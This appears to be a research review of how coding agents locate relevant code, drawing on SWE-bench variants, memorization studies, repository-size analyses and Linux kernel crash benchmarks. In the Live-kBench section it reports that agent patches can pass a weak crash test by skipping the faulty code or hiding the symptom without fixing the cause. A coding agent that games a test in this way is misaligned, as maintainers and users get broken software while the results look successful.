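The simplest scaffold has the highest F1 by a wide margin, and the benchmark's developers conclude that the others may be over-engineered. But it resolved fewer tasks than three of them. Prometheus resolved the most, with an F1 of only 0.40, and the three scaffolds with the highest recall all resolved more tasks than the two with the lowest. Five scaffolds are too few to establish that recall matters more than precision, but it might, because an agent can ignore a file it opened unnecessarily but can't correctly edit one it never found.

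An agent may open the right file and still not use it. *ContextBench* also required each agent to declare, before submitting its patch, which code it considered essential. Agents left out some of the relevant code they had inspected. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Devstral 2 left out much more of it than GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which also resolved more tasks.

### Files that search tends to miss

A search can only find files that exist, but some fixes create new ones. In the issues Fattha and colleagues studied, developers added 10 source files and 175 other files, such as tests and changelog entries. The best methods predicted the exact path of 30% of the source files and 2% of the others. Most of the others don't affect whether the program works, and adding a test under a different name isn't a mistake. Leaving out a source file is more serious, although it might also work under a different name.

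Agents also miss documentation when only its subject connects it to the code. The older Ansible issues required changes to 16 documentation files, mostly user guides, and the issues did not mention them. The best configurations found only 29% of these files, compared with more than 70% of the code files. In qutebrowser, the model with its own tools found 85% of the documentation files and Codex found 91%. Nine of the 11 documentation changes in qutebrowser were to a single reference page, which is generated from the file that defines the settings, so an agent that finds that file has a clear way to find the page.

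Tests rarely check prose, so an agent can leave out a user guide and still resolve a benchmark task. A maintainer reviewing the pull request would probably ask for the guide.

### Correct fixes in other files

All these scores are based on the developers' own change, although many bugs can be fixed in more than one place. In the library program, `loans.py` could store the first day a book is late instead of the last day it is on time. Both faulty comparisons would then give the right result, though the field name would be misleading. The tests could pass, but the agent would be scored as having found neither of the two files in the gold patch.

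*AInsteinBench* (2025), a set of 244 tasks from scientific software, tries to allow for this. A language model first removes the files in the gold patch that the tests do not depend on. An agent then gets credit for each remaining file it runs any command on, even just to view it. Scores still tended to fall as the number of required files grew. *AInsteinBench* attributes this to agents finding valid fixes elsewhere, but does not report how often that happened. Finding every file is also harder when there are more of them, so either cause could explain the decline.

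*ContextBench* supports using one standard answer for what an agent should read. For each of 82 tasks, it took two different patches that passed the tests and marked the code each one depended on. On average, the two sets of code shared 95% of their combined content. The result is weaker evidence about which files an agent must edit, because the two patches were equivalent in meaning and such patches often edit the same places.

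### Naming files from memory

An agent can also find the right file without searching, because the model saw the project during training. Liang and colleagues gave ten models only a project's name and the text of an issue, and asked for the path of a file to fix. OpenAI's o3 named a correct file in 76% of SWE-bench Verified tasks, and in 70% when they excluded issues that mention a file path or an import statement.

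To find out whether o3 remembered these issues or just knew the projects well, Liang and colleagues tested it on other issues, again leaving out those that mention a path. It named a correct file for 50% of more recent issues from the same projects and 47% of issues from seven other popular projects, including NumPy and pandas. The drop from 70% to 50% within the same projects suggests that some of the Verified issues or their fixes were in its training data. The drop may also reflect the hand-checking of Verified issues, since clearer issues make the right file easier to guess. The 47% shows how often a model can name a correct file using general knowledge of popular projects and their naming habits.

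Guessing works less well when a fix requires changes to several files in a less famous project. Without access to the repository, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an F1 of 0.362 on Fattha and colleagues' issues. More than a third of the paths Haiku named were for source files that did not exist, and this share fell to 1% once it could explore the repository with its tools.

In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested how much agents depend on familiar names by disguising the repositories in SWE-bench Verified. They rewrote the issue, renamed files, classes and functions, reordered the code in the relevant files, and rewrote the code near the bug without changing its behavior. Django's `QuerySet`, for example, might become `LedgerSuite`. The resolve rates of four models fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points. The largest drop came from a model tested only on the 300 tasks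 with the strongest signs of memorization. Renaming caused most of the decline, while rewriting the issue made little or no difference.

The agents still solved most of the tasks they had solved before, but they had to search much more. For the two models that Chen and colleagues analyzed in detail, more than 80% of the additional steps were spent exploring the repository rather than editing or testing. In one Django task, the agent took 37 steps with the original names and 217 with the new ones, but submitted the same patch both times.

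The disguise may also make the tasks harder for an agent with no memory of the project, since "Ledger" is a worse name than "Query" for a database query. To check this, Chen and colleagues used 110 tasks more recent than GPT-5.4-mini. The model resolved 19 of them (17.3%) with or without the disguise. A decline proportional to the one on Verified would have been only four or five tasks, so the result supports the memory explanation but doesn't rule out that worse names also play a part.

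### How much of the repository agents read

Agents solve many SWE-bench Verified tasks after opening very few files. *REPOMIRAGE* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counted the files that agents opened in the tasks they solved. GPT-5 opened 2.15 files on average, and in 54% of cases it opened only one. DeepSeek-V3.2 opened 3.97 on average. We would expect this if most of the fixes are in a single file and the issue, the file names or the model's memory points to it. A high score on Verified is therefore weak evidence that an agent can gather information from across a repository.

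Li and colleagues then changed the repositories so that agents could no longer rely on such direct clues. The programs still worked as before, and the issues and the tests stayed the same. In the library program, the three changes would look like this:

- If `fees.py` imports something from another file, the import now passes through a chain of four extra files.
- `fees.py` gets a new name, and a folder called `fees` takes its place and redirects to it. Nearby are decoy files that closely resemble the original.
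- The amount of the late fee moves out of `fees.py` into a separate data file.

The average resolve rate of eight models fell from 66.8% to 49.8%, and the average number of files they opened rose from 4.8 to 13.2. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost the least in relative terms, going from 75.2% to 63.2%, and GPT-4.1 lost the most, going from 38.4% to 18.2%. Each of the three changes lowered performance by itself, and combining them lowered it further.

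Li and colleagues also turned the alterations into three separate tasks, in which the agent has to repair a broken chain of imports, work out which of several similar files the program really uses, or restore the missing names of values in a data file. Across these and the Verified tasks that already needed edits to several files, the average success rate was 25.3%. Three of the four kinds of task are new, so this rate is not directly comparable with the 66.8%. For the multi-file issues, where the work stayed the same, the average fell from 35% to 18%.

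Real projects have indirect imports and settings in separate files, but few have chains of four empty steps or decoys built to mislead. The results show that agents depend on direct clues, but they don't show how often ordinary repositories lack those clues.

When the clues disappeared, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 read more files before their first edit, and after reading one file they were more likely to go on to another. Li and colleagues suspected that the agents had trouble putting together what they had read, so they gave them a short description of how the parts of the altered repository were connected. GPT-5's success rate at repairing import chains rose from 11% to 82%, but the description supplied much of what the agent was supposed to work out. In a fairer test, the agent explored first, wrote its own summary of the relevant files and their connections, and only then started on the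 solution. This raised the success rate of all four models tested, on all four kinds of task, without giving them any outside information about the repository.

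## What happens to success as the repository grows

Agents tend to do worse in larger repositories, but it is much less clear whether size is the reason. Large projects may also have harder bugs, vaguer reports and slower tests, or they may be more familiar to the model, which would help. In a 2025 test on 93 Python projects, the success rate fell steeply as the number of files rose, although other figures from the same experiment do not fit that pattern. Agents also find the right file less often in the Linux kernel, which has tens of millions of lines, but their success there depends heavily on whether the bug report contains the file's name.

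### What grows along with the code

Fixing a bug takes the same edit when the project around it grows. If the library's lending program became one folder in a city's 70,000-file software, the late-fee fix would still change one line in each of two files. The agent's work would get harder in other ways.

An agent would get more search results in a larger repository. Suppose that one file in every 500 contains the word "overdue". A search for it finds 2 files in a repository of 1,000 and 140 in a repository of 70,000. SWE-agent limits results to 50, so in the larger repository the agent has to add another word to its search. If one in 20 of the matching files also contains "email", seven are left, and the agent can read them all. But if the file it needs contains "message" instead, the narrower search will miss it.

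Ranking the files with BM25 does not avoid the problem. The formula gives "overdue" almost the same weight in both repositories (5.99 and 6.21) because a similar share of files contain it, but 70 times as many files score points for it in the larger one.

Similar names also become more common. If a city charges for parking and school meals as well as late books, its repository might have three files called `fees.py`, and only one is the right one. The symptom can be further from its cause, too. The library's email might go out through a messaging service that all departments share, with several layers of code between the wrong email and the comparison that caused it.

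Building and testing also take longer. The library's 40 tests might finish in a second, so an agent can try an idea, see it fail and try another. In a system that takes half an hour to build, the same agent can test far fewer ideas.

Some clues, however, don't get weaker as the repository grows. An unusual error message or function name may still appear in only one place in the code, and a text search finds it almost as easily among 70,000 files as among 12. Size should therefore matter most when the issue contains no such clue.

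### Success by patch size and repository size

In May 2025, Zhang and colleagues measured the effects of repository size and patch size with a single agent. Their benchmark, SWE-bench-Live, has 1,319 tasks from issues filed between January 2024 and April 2025. The repositories average 423 Python files and 85,000 lines, with medians of 222 files and 52,000 lines. The gold patches edit an average of 3.3 files, 9 hunks and 103 lines, with medians of 2 files, 3 hunks and 24 lines. These patches are more spread out than those in SWE-bench.

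The agent, the OpenHands scaffold with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, resolved 19.25% of the tasks when allowed up to 60 steps per task. The table shows how this rate varied along each axis.

| Tasks | Resolve rate |
|---|---|
| Patch edits one file and fewer than five lines | 48% |
| Patch edits three or more files, or more than 100 lines | Below 10% |
| Patch edits seven or more files | 0% |
| Repository has fewer than 100 files and 20,000 lines | Often above 20% |
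| Repository has more than 500 files | Rarely above 5% |

Success falls with patch size about as much as we would expect from the number of edits alone. If an agent had an independent 48% chance of getting each edit right, it would get three out of three right 11% of the time and seven out of seven right 0.6% of the time. The match is partly luck, since edits in wide patches are often longer than five lines and are not really independent.

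The drop with repository size is harder to interpret, because a one-file fix should not become more difficult in the same way just because the project has more files. Zhang and colleagues plotted a single success rate for each repository against its size. They did not report one-file fixes separately for small and large repositories, so the results may mix the effect of size with the effect of how many files a change touches. They also call size an imperfect guide to difficulty, since agents did badly in some small projects too.

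### Checking the size claim against the same experiment

A comparison in the same experiment points the other way. Eight of the 93 repositories were already in the original SWE-bench, and Zhang and colleagues compared them with the other 85.

| | Tasks | Average files | Average lines | Resolve rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projects from SWE-bench | 216 | 744 | 223,000 | 22.96% |
| Other projects | 1,103 | 383 | 68,000 | 18.89% |

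The SWE-bench projects have about twice as many files and more than three times as many lines, but the agent did slightly better on them. With only 216 tasks in the first group, the four-point gap could easily be due to chance, so it isn't evidence that large repositories are easier. But the result is hard to reconcile with a fall from over 20% to under 5%.

Four of the eight projects (Matplotlib, Pylint, Sphinx and SymPy) have more than 500 files, and they account for 183 of the 216 tasks. The agent resolved about 50 of the 216. Even if those included all 33 tasks in the four smaller projects, it must have resolved about 17 of the 183, or 9%. If it did equally well in both groups, it resolved 23% of the tasks in each. Either way, its success rate across the four large projects is well above 5%.

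Both results can be right because the 5% figure counts repositories, and many of them have very few tasks. In the list that Zhang and colleagues published, 25 repositories have more than 500 files, and 12 of those have fewer than ten tasks. Matplotlib alone has 85 tasks, more than those 12 combined. An agent with a 19% chance of solving any task would score zero about two-thirds of the time in a repository with two tasks. The rule that large repositories "rarely" exceed 5% can therefore hold for most of them but not for the ones that contain a large share of the tasks.

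Larger repositories could still be harder for agents, even if the comparison doesn't show it. Zhang and colleagues suspect that agents are overfitted to the SWE-bench repositories, which developers of models and scaffolds have used for testing since 2023. Models have also seen a lot of text about these well-known projects, and familiarity could make up for size. Differences in patch size could also hide the difficulty. If these projects' newer patches are as narrow as their patches in the original SWE-bench, the agent had easier edits to make in the larger repositories. Zhang and colleagues do not give patch sizes for the two groups, so we can't tell how much this matters.

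These other influences can be large. With the same settings, the same agent resolved 43.20% of SWE-bench Verified, nearly twice its rate on the new tasks from eight of the same 12 projects. The projects grew too little between the two sets of issues to explain this gap of 20 points. Better explanations are that SWE-bench Verified has narrower patches, clearer issues and fixes that the model saw in training, which may together account for the gap.

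Even the largest repositories in SWE-bench-Live are small by industrial standards. SymPy has the most code, with 760,000 lines of Python, and none of the others reaches 360,000. We therefore can't learn from this experiment what happens to success rates at ten million lines.

### Newer models and larger projects

Claude 3.7 Sonnet is now several generations old, so the absolute scores above are out of date. *RepoMod-Bench* (2026), a newer benchmark, also found a steep decline with size in agents running on models such as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Its tasks involve modernizing programs by translating the whole codebase. The average pass rate was 15.3% on projects with more than 50,000 lines. On the largest project, the 211,000-line calculator program Qalculate, the best agent reached 19.5%.

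*RepoMod-Bench* attributes the decline to the difficulty of keeping a consistent understanding of the architecture across thousands of connected files, since current agents can read files as they need them. That may be right, but in this task a larger repository always means a larger change. An agent has more chances to make a mistake when translating 211,000 lines than when translating 10,000, even if it understands both programs equally well. The result is therefore weak evidence about how agents handle a small fix in a large repository.

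Some tests use much larger codebases. The benchmark in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) includes the browsers Chromium (about 35 million lines) and Firefox (20 million) and the compiler project LLVM (15 million). It compares agents that have the code on their own disk with agents that reach the same code through a retrieval server, so it tests search tools at this scale rather than the effect of scale.

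### Finding one file in the Linux kernel

The Linux kernel offers a better test of repository size because researchers have selected kernel bugs with very small fixes. *Taming System Complexity* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduces LinuxFLBench, a benchmark of 250 user-reported kernel bugs. The researchers started with 2,138 reports that had a patch attached, kept the 635 whose fix changed exactly one source file, and then checked those by hand. The kernel versions average 28,808 files and 11.5 million lines, about ten times as many files and 26 times as many lines as the average SWE-bench task. The largest version has 67,073 files and 28 million lines.

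The agents only had to rank the files, not repair the bug. All three agents ran on GPT-4o. The table also includes plain BM25.

| Method | Right file ranked first | Right file in the first ten |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | 41.6% | 58.4% |
| AutoCodeRover | 38.8% | 49.6% |
| Agentless | 36.8% | 50.4% |
| BM25 | 16.8% | 39.6% |

In earlier experiments on SWE-bench, the same agents found the right file about 70% of the time. Their accuracy in the kernel was 17 to 32 percentage points lower. Change scope can't explain the drop, because every kernel fix is in a single file. For 104 of the 250 bugs, none of the three agents ranked the right file first.

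To find out why, Zhou and colleagues read cases that all three agents had failed. The agents often found the right directory or module but picked the wrong file in it. The kernel directories in the benchmark average 16 files each, compared with 8 in SWE-bench, and files in the same directory tend to be related. In other cases, the agents settled on a few likely causes and never considered the real one.

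Zhou and colleagues addressed both mistakes with an add-on called LinuxFL+. It adds other files from the same part of the repository to an agent's list, along with files connected to possible causes that kernel developers have discussed on their mailing list. This raised the share of bugs with the right file in first place by 7.2 to 11.2 percentage points, depending on the agent. The agents had therefore lost some accuracy by stopping the search too early.

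But the kernel differs from a large Python project in more than size. It is written mostly in C, runs on many kinds of hardware and gives users little information when something goes wrong. Scores also depended heavily on the symptom. Zhou and colleagues scored each result by the reciprocal of the right file's position in the list, so first place scores 1 and second 0.5. The agents averaged 0.83 on faults in the watchdog, a timer that restarts a frozen machine, but only 0.19 on failures to start up and 0.17 on slow performance. The code is the same size in all three cases, but a watchdog fault points to a small part of the kernel, while slow performance could come from almost anywhere in it.

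### When the bug report leaves out the faulty file

Comparing bugs within the kernel is the clearest way to separate the effect of repository size from that of poor information, because the size stays roughly the same. SWE-agent scored 0.66 on the reciprocal scale when a report in LinuxFLBench contained the name of the faulty file, and 0.34 when it did not. The other two agents' scores dropped by about the same amount.

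Two later studies looked at crashes instead of bugs reported by users. The crashes come mostly from Syzkaller, a program that sends the kernel unusual requests until it fails. A crash report is generated automatically and includes a trace of the functions that were running at the time. *Towards Better Linux Kernel Fault Localization* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduced a system called CoHiKer and tested it on 210 crashes. *KernelDiag* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested another system on 279. Both studies used the model DeepSeek-V3 and compared their own system with Agentless and LinuxFL+. The table shows how often each method ranked a faulty file first.

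| Method | Crashes | All | Faulty file in the report | Faulty file not in the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoHiKer | 210 | 55.2% | 69.8% | 6.1% |
| Agentless | 210 | 52.9% | 68.5% | 0% |
| LinuxFL+ | 210 | 43.6% | 55.6% | 4.1% |
| KernelDiag | 279 | 66.0% | 70.9% | 31.4% |
| LinuxFL+ | 279 | 51.6% | 59.0% | 0% |
| Agentless | 279 | 50.2% | 57.4% | 0% |

When the faulty file appears in the report, the best methods are right about 70% of the time, roughly what older agents achieved on SWE-bench. The comparison is only approximate because the methods and models differ, but a similar result makes sense. If one of the handful of files in the trace is at fault, the agent only has to choose among those, and the tens of thousands of other files hardly matter.

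Without that clue, the agent has to search the kernel, and most methods almost always fail. In one of CoHiKer's cases, the trace pointed to five files for memory, processes and kernel entry. The fault was in a sixth, `fs/proc/task_mmu.c`, part of the kernel code that presents information about running programs as files. LinuxFL+ still had 3,371 candidate files after narrowing its search.

In this case, CoHiKer made small changes to the test that triggered the crash, such as a different size or address, and checked which changes made the crash go away. Comparing the results showed that the crash depended on one particular operation. CoHiKer then narrowed the candidates to 18 files and ranked the right one first.

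KernelDiag did better on crashes of this kind by using more evidence. Besides the crash report, it uses the kernel's log messages and the system calls (requests from programs to the kernel) that led to the crash. It traces each log message back to the line of code that wrote it. In one example, a file system crashed while looking up a directory, but the log had recorded a checksum error earlier, when the disk was mounted. The bug was in the mounting code, in a file that did not appear in the crash report.

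For the 35 crashes whose reports did not include the faulty file, KernelDiag ranked that file first in 11 and in the top ten in 29. The older methods never ranked it first and ranked it in the top ten in only 7. The gain is not purely due to better information, because KernelDiag also uses a different method of reasoning about the code, and the study did not give the older methods the additional logs. But the kernel was just as large for every method, so the gain shows that many of the failures were avoidable despite its size.

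A missing clue may still hurt agents more in a larger repository. On SWE-bench Verified, Liang and colleagues found that o3 was only slightly worse at naming a file from memory when the issue gave no path or import. But the model knew those projects well and people had written the issues, so comparing this result with those on kernel crashes doesn't isolate the effect of size. That would require equally sparse reports from small and large projects that the model knows equally well.

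### Repairing crashes when every test is slow

In *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs*, Huang, Mathai and colleagues (2026) tested the whole repair, not just the first step of finding the file. Their benchmark, Live-kBench, collects new kernel crashes every week. Its first release has 534 crashes from April 2024 to December 2025. The kernel has more than 20 million lines, and they note that compiling it and testing a single patch can take 30 minutes or more.

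Claude Opus 4.5 in the simple scaffold mini-SWE-agent stopped 74% of the crashes on its first attempt. The test is much weaker than those for ordinary Python projects, where many scores are lower. The evaluator takes the program that caused the crash, runs it 25 more times, and checks that the kernel doesn't crash. A patch can pass by skipping the faulty code, even if that disables something users need.

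Huang and colleagues therefore had a language model compare each patch with the kernel developers' fix. Only about 20% of Claude's patches both stopped the crash and had the same structure and logic as the developers' version. This standard is too strict, because a different fix can be just as good. The share of correct repairs is therefore between 20% and 74%, which is too wide a range to tell how much harder repairs are in the kernel than in SWE-bench.

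The experiment shows more clearly how much slow builds delay agents. Agents could send a patch to a separate cluster of machines, which compiled the kernel and reported whether it still crashed. Runs in which the patch compiled took 20 minutes on average, even though the cluster reused earlier compilation work. With Gemini 3 Pro, the agent used this tool 1.8 times per task and spent 33 minutes waiting for it, compared with less than 5 minutes waiting for the model.

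Waiting for feedback helped on the weaker measure of success. Gemini 3 Pro stopped 58% of crashes without the tool and 75% with it. But the share of patches equivalent to the developers' fix stayed at 15%, and the agent was no better at picking the right files. Some of the additional successes were probably patches that hid the symptom without fixing the cause. In a smaller project, an agent might have had a whole test suite to catch such patches, with results in minutes or seconds.

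Large systems can also make a correct repair look like a failure. Gemini 3 Pro failed to stop 52 of the crashes in ten attempts each. In some of these cases, its patch fixed the original fault, but the kernel then crashed from an existing bug elsewhere.

Part of the difficulty also comes from the debugging itself. Huang and colleagues point out that earlier models working from a single prompt resolved very few kernel crashes, even when given the exact files to change.

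Live-kBench provides a separate measure of familiarity. Gemini 3 Pro's training data ends in January 2025, so Huang and colleagues compared crashes that developers fixed before and after that date. The patches were about equally small in both groups. Over ten attempts per crash, the agent stopped an average of 78% of the older crashes and 73% of the newer ones. Its patches matched the developers' fix 17% of the time for older crashes and 14% for newer ones. Having possibly seen the fix or related discussion thus added about five points to the share of crashes stopped, with the size of the repository unchanged. A benefit of that size could explain the four-point lead of the well-known projects in SWE-bench-Live, although knowing a project in general differs from having seen a particular fix.

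### Repository size and real pull requests

Outside benchmarks, developers decide which tasks to give an agent and whether to accept the result. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Merged, Not Measured*, studied 1,262 pull requests in which coding agents tried to make a program faster or less wasteful. Of the 1,105 that were no longer open, 57% were merged. The merge rate was 64% in small repositories, 61% in mid-sized ones and 44% in large ones.

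"Size" here means the number of stars GitHub users have given a project, so this is not the same decline as in SWE-bench-Live, though it looks similar. A small repository has at most 347 stars and a large one has at least 2,577. Popular projects often have more code, but a widely used tool can be tiny and a huge company system can have no stars. In these figures, popular projects accept fewer of these pull requests, which may have nothing to do with the amount of code.

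The pattern also differs by agent:

| Agent | Accepted in repositories with few stars | Accepted in repositories with many stars |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | 61% | 42% |
| OpenAI Codex | 70% | 67% |
| Devin | 19% | 35% |

If more code made the agents' work worse, we would expect all three to decline. The differences may arise partly because different people decide whether to merge the work. Codex opens pull requests from the account of the developer who runs it, and that developer merged 81% of the ones that were merged. Copilot and Devin use bot accounts, so someone else has to approve their work, and a popular project may have stricter reviewers. Acceptance was also higher where the agent had a long record of merged work in the repository (70%) than where it had little or none (31% to 37%).

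An accepted change may also not work as intended. Qi and colleagues reran 30 of the merged changes and found that 18 delivered the promised improvement, while 9 showed no significant gain or made the program slower. They chose changes that were practical to run, so these shares may not hold for the other merged changes. A lower acceptance rate in popular projects could mean that the agents did worse work there or that reviewers caught more of the bad work.

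*For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (Russo, 2026) used a more direct measure of size, the codebase's size on disk, to study how long agents' pull requests stayed open in 392 repositories. After allowing for the size of the change, the agent, and the project's stars, language and activity, about two-fifths of the variation in that time was between repositories. Adding size on disk and the codebase's age explained only another 0.7% to 0.8% of the differences between projects.

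Size and age also explained little about whether projects rejected agents' work. They explained the most about how often a pull request conflicted with other changes, at 11.5% of the remaining variation between projects. But the calculation already included stars and activity, which larger projects often have more of, so these small figures measure only what size and age add. Waiting time is also a poor measure of difficulty. In the wider set of projects that Russo drew on, 58% of the merged pull requests were merged within six minutes, which left little time for a careful check.

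Reviewers do seem to mention code outside the change more often in larger repositories. Farrag examined about 92,000 review comments on agents' pull requests in 2,034 repositories and found that about 6.5% mentioned existing code outside the change. In one case, an agent was documenting how to evaluate a table of data, and the reviewer pointed out that most users would want a different function, defined in a file the agent had not touched. The odds of such a comment rose by 35% with every tenfold increase in the number of code files, which would raise a share of 6.5% to about 8.6%.

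This could mean that agents miss more of the relevant code when there is more of it, or that reviewers in larger projects have more existing code to recommend, whoever wrote the change. The comparison with people favors the second explanation, because comments on human pull requests in the same repositories showed a similar rise. Farrag found a slightly steeper rise for agents in the main analysis, but the difference disappeared when he compared pull requests of similar size from the same repository and month. Most of the increase was between small repositories and those with up to about 3,000 code files. Above that size, the estimates are too uncertain to show whether the increase continues.

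## What finding the right code is worth

An agent that always found the right code would still fail many tasks, because it would still have to write a correct fix. Researchers estimate how many by giving the agent the location of the change from the gold patch, which is called oracle localization. In one test, this helped three repair systems solve 6 to 14 percentage points more tasks, but they still failed more than half. When methods were given the location for 80 difficult kernel crashes, none fixed more than two. Better search probably helps more in large or unfamiliar codebases, where agents miss the right files more often, but there is less evidence for this.

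### The most that better search could add

An agent's resolve rate has two parts, depending on whether it found the code:

```
resolve rate = F × R + (1 − F) × E
```

- F is the share of tasks in which the agent finds the code that the gold patch changes.
- R is its resolve rate on those tasks.
- E is its resolve rate on the other tasks, which it solves by changing something elsewhere.

Perfect search would raise F to 1, so the resolve rate would be R. The gain would be (1 − F) × (R − E), which is large only if the agent often misses the right code but is good at fixing it when it finds it.

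Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Localization*, provide the numbers for Agentless, the system that narrows its search in fixed stages. Running on the model DeepSeek-V3, it solved 84 of the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite. It solved 38.1% of the tasks in which it had picked out at least some of the lines that the gold patch edits, and 1.2% of the rest. These rates correspond to 83 of 218 tasks and 1 of 82:

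```
0.727 × 0.381 + 0.273 × 0.012 = 0.280
```

If Agentless had found the right code every time and fixed it at the same rate, it would have solved 38.1% of the tasks, or about 114. That is 30 more than it solved, but it leaves 186 unsolved. In 135 of the 216 tasks it failed, Agentless had already found some of the right lines.

This estimate could be too high or too low. Tasks whose code is hard to find may also be harder to fix, for example because the issue is vague, in which case perfect search would add less than estimated. But Agentless often had only some of the lines, and it might do better with all of them.

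### Three systems with the location given

Zhao and colleagues also ran an experiment with Agentless and two other systems: KGCompass, which ranks functions using a graph of the repository, and ExpeRepair, which draws on a memory of earlier repairs. They took the file names and line numbers from each gold patch, but not its new code, and added the old code at those lines to each system's list of places to edit. Each system then built its own prompt and wrote a patch as usual.

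The table shows the number of tasks solved out of 300. The predicted figures assume that each system's success rate across all 300 tasks would match its rate on the tasks where it found the right code by itself.

| System | Own search | Location given, predicted | Location given, actual | Newly solved | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agentless | 84 | 114 | 121 | 46 | 9 |
| KGCompass | 88 | 136 | 129 | 54 | 13 |
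| ExpeRepair | 98 | 104 | 117 | 43 | 24 |

All three systems improved, but the best solved only 43%. The predictions are within 13 tasks of the results, so the simple formula is fairly accurate here.

The gains were larger with GPT-4.1, especially for KGCompass, which went from solving 55 tasks to 126, while Agentless went from 74 to 109. KGCompass may have gained more because its own search was weaker. With DeepSeek-V3, it ranked a correct file first in 35% of tasks, compared with 72% for Agentless.

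Having the location nearly eliminated cases in which the system submitted no patch. With DeepSeek-V3, these cases fell from 97 to 9 across the three systems. But most of the additional patches were wrong.

The results also depend on how a system presents the location to the model. When Zhao and colleagues put all three systems into a common repair program, KGCompass and ExpeRepair solved just over 50% of the tasks with the location given. Agentless solved only 37%, but this rose to 51% when it also used the common method of turning the locations into a prompt. The model and the locations were the same in both cases, so the 14-point difference came from the prompt. DeepSeek-V3 can therefore do better with the right location than the systems' scores of around 40%.

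More attempts also helped, but only on some tasks. Zhao and colleagues gave each system the location and ten tries per task, and counted the task as solved if any of the ten patches passed the tests. KGCompass did best, solving 56% of the tasks. All three systems failed on 101 of the tasks, even with 30 tries per task between them. The most common problems in the logs for these tasks were wrong calls to other code, crashes while running, incomplete fixes and missing imports.

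Search can also supply useful code and information beyond the lines to edit. When Zhao and colleagues added KGCompass's material on related issues and functions to Agentless's prompt, the share of issues solved within ten tries rose from 51% to 61%. Filler text of the same length made no difference, and material from a different issue in the same repository lowered the score slightly. So oracle localization that supplies only the edited lines understates how much a very good search could help.

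### Why some tasks were lost

Each system failed some tasks when given the right location, even though it had solved them without it. Agentless and ExpeRepair had already found at least some of the right lines in all of these cases, and KGCompass had in 9 of 13. In those cases the location added little new information, but it changed the prompt, and a model may write a different patch when its prompt changes.

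Even the same prompt can give different results from one run to the next. In *What Context Does a Coding Agent Actually Need to Act?*, Sam-Bodden (2026) ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 twice on 70 tasks, using the same prompts and setting the randomness of the model's output as low as possible. The model solved 25 tasks in the first run and 23 in the second, and six tasks (9%) were solved in only one of the two runs.

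At that rate, about 26 of 300 tasks would change between identical runs, roughly half of them for the worse. This could account for all the tasks that Agentless and KGCompass lost. ExpeRepair lost 24 tasks, more than we would expect from this variation, so the change to its prompt may have displaced something useful. But the model and systems were different, and their results may vary more between runs than Claude's did.

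### Multi-file tasks with every file given

Nearly all SWE-bench Lite tasks require changes to only one file, so they don't show how much knowing the location helps with wider changes. Sam-Bodden measured this on 70 tasks, all the usable ones in SWE-bench Verified whose gold patch edits two or more files. The model received every file it had to edit but had to write its patch without running any code.

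| What the model received | Average length in tokens | Tasks solved (of 70) |
|---|---|---|
| The whole files | 25,400 | 19 |
| The parts to edit, with outlines of the rest | 8,600 | 23 |
| Only the parts to edit | 6,900 | 25 |

The differences between the rows are small enough to be due to chance. In the second and third rows, the model could also see which parts of the files needed editing, yet it failed on about two-thirds of the tasks. An agent that could run tests and correct its mistakes would probably do better.

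Sam-Bodden also tested whether a description of the code could replace the code. He asked the model 45 questions about how 15 classes behave, based on the tests for those classes. It answered 27 correctly from the source code but only 4 from a short summary, whether a small model or a leading one had written it. A search tool that returns only summaries may therefore find the right code without giving the agent what it needs to make the fix.

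### Kernel crashes with and without the location

In *SoK*, Bai, She and colleagues (2026) compared thirteen repair methods on 80 Linux kernel crashes. They chose crashes for which the kernel's developers had to revise their own first fix, so these bugs are harder than most. Eleven of the methods had to find the code themselves. These included agents running on Claude Fable 5 and Codex 5.6, as well as CrashFixer, a system designed for the kernel. The other two, both based on the kGym platform, received the names of the files to change, and one also received the functions.

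A patch counts as fixing the crash if it resolves the same underlying cause as the developers' fix. The last three columns show how often each method edited the same places as the developers.

| Method | Fixed (of 80) | Partly fixed (of 80) | Edits at least one right file | Edits exactly the right files | Edits exactly the right functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrashFixer | 5 | 20 | 61% | 45% | 14% |
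| Codex 5.6 agent | 4 | 17 | 64% | 46% | 16% |
| RGym ExplorationAgent | 4 | 16 | 56% | 44% | 14% |
| Best of several samples | 3 | 20 | 55% | 44% | 12% |
| Claude Fable 5 agent | 3 | 19 | 62% | 45% | 15% |
| One prompt | 2 | 21 | 65% | 48% | 15% |
| RGym SimpleAgent | 2 | 14 | 60% | 42% | 14% |
| AutoCodeRover | 2 | 9 | 55% | 41% | 14% |
| RepairAgent | 1 | 4 | 59% | 41% | 15% |
| ThinkRepair | 0 | 23 | 66% | 45% | 15% |
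| ChatRepair | 0 | 6 | 55% | 39% | 12% |
| kGym, files and functions given | 2 | 4 | 95% | 80% | 64% |
| kGym, files given | 0 | 10 | 100% | 95% | 21% |

No method fixed more than 5 of the 80 crashes. Bai and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is writing a correct fix, because the two kGym methods were told where to make the change and still fixed only two crashes between them.

Those two rows are weaker evidence than they look. With a single prompt and no help, the model fixed two crashes and partly fixed 21, which is better than either method that was given the location. Giving the model the right file name is unlikely to have made it that much worse, so the kGym methods probably differ from the others in some other way. Bai and colleagues did not give the location to the Claude or Codex agents, so we don't know how much it would have helped them.

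The other rows support the conclusion better. The Claude agent edited at least one correct file for about 50 crashes and fixed three of them. If it had edited a correct file every time and kept the same success rate, it would have fixed about five.

If finding the code means editing exactly the right functions, the possible gain from perfect search looks much larger. The Claude agent did this in only about 12 crashes. If its three fixes were all among those, its success rate there was 25%, and at that rate perfect search would mean 20 fixes out of 80. But the kGym method that was given the functions edited exactly the right ones in about 51 crashes and still fixed only two. Choosing the right functions may often be a sign that the agent has understood the bug, and in that case a list of their names would not be enough.

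The scoring is reasonably reliable but not exact. Two language models judged every patch, and two of the researchers settled their disagreements. For 36 patches, Bai and colleagues could also build the kernel and rerun the crash, and the result matched the judges' verdict for 32 of them.

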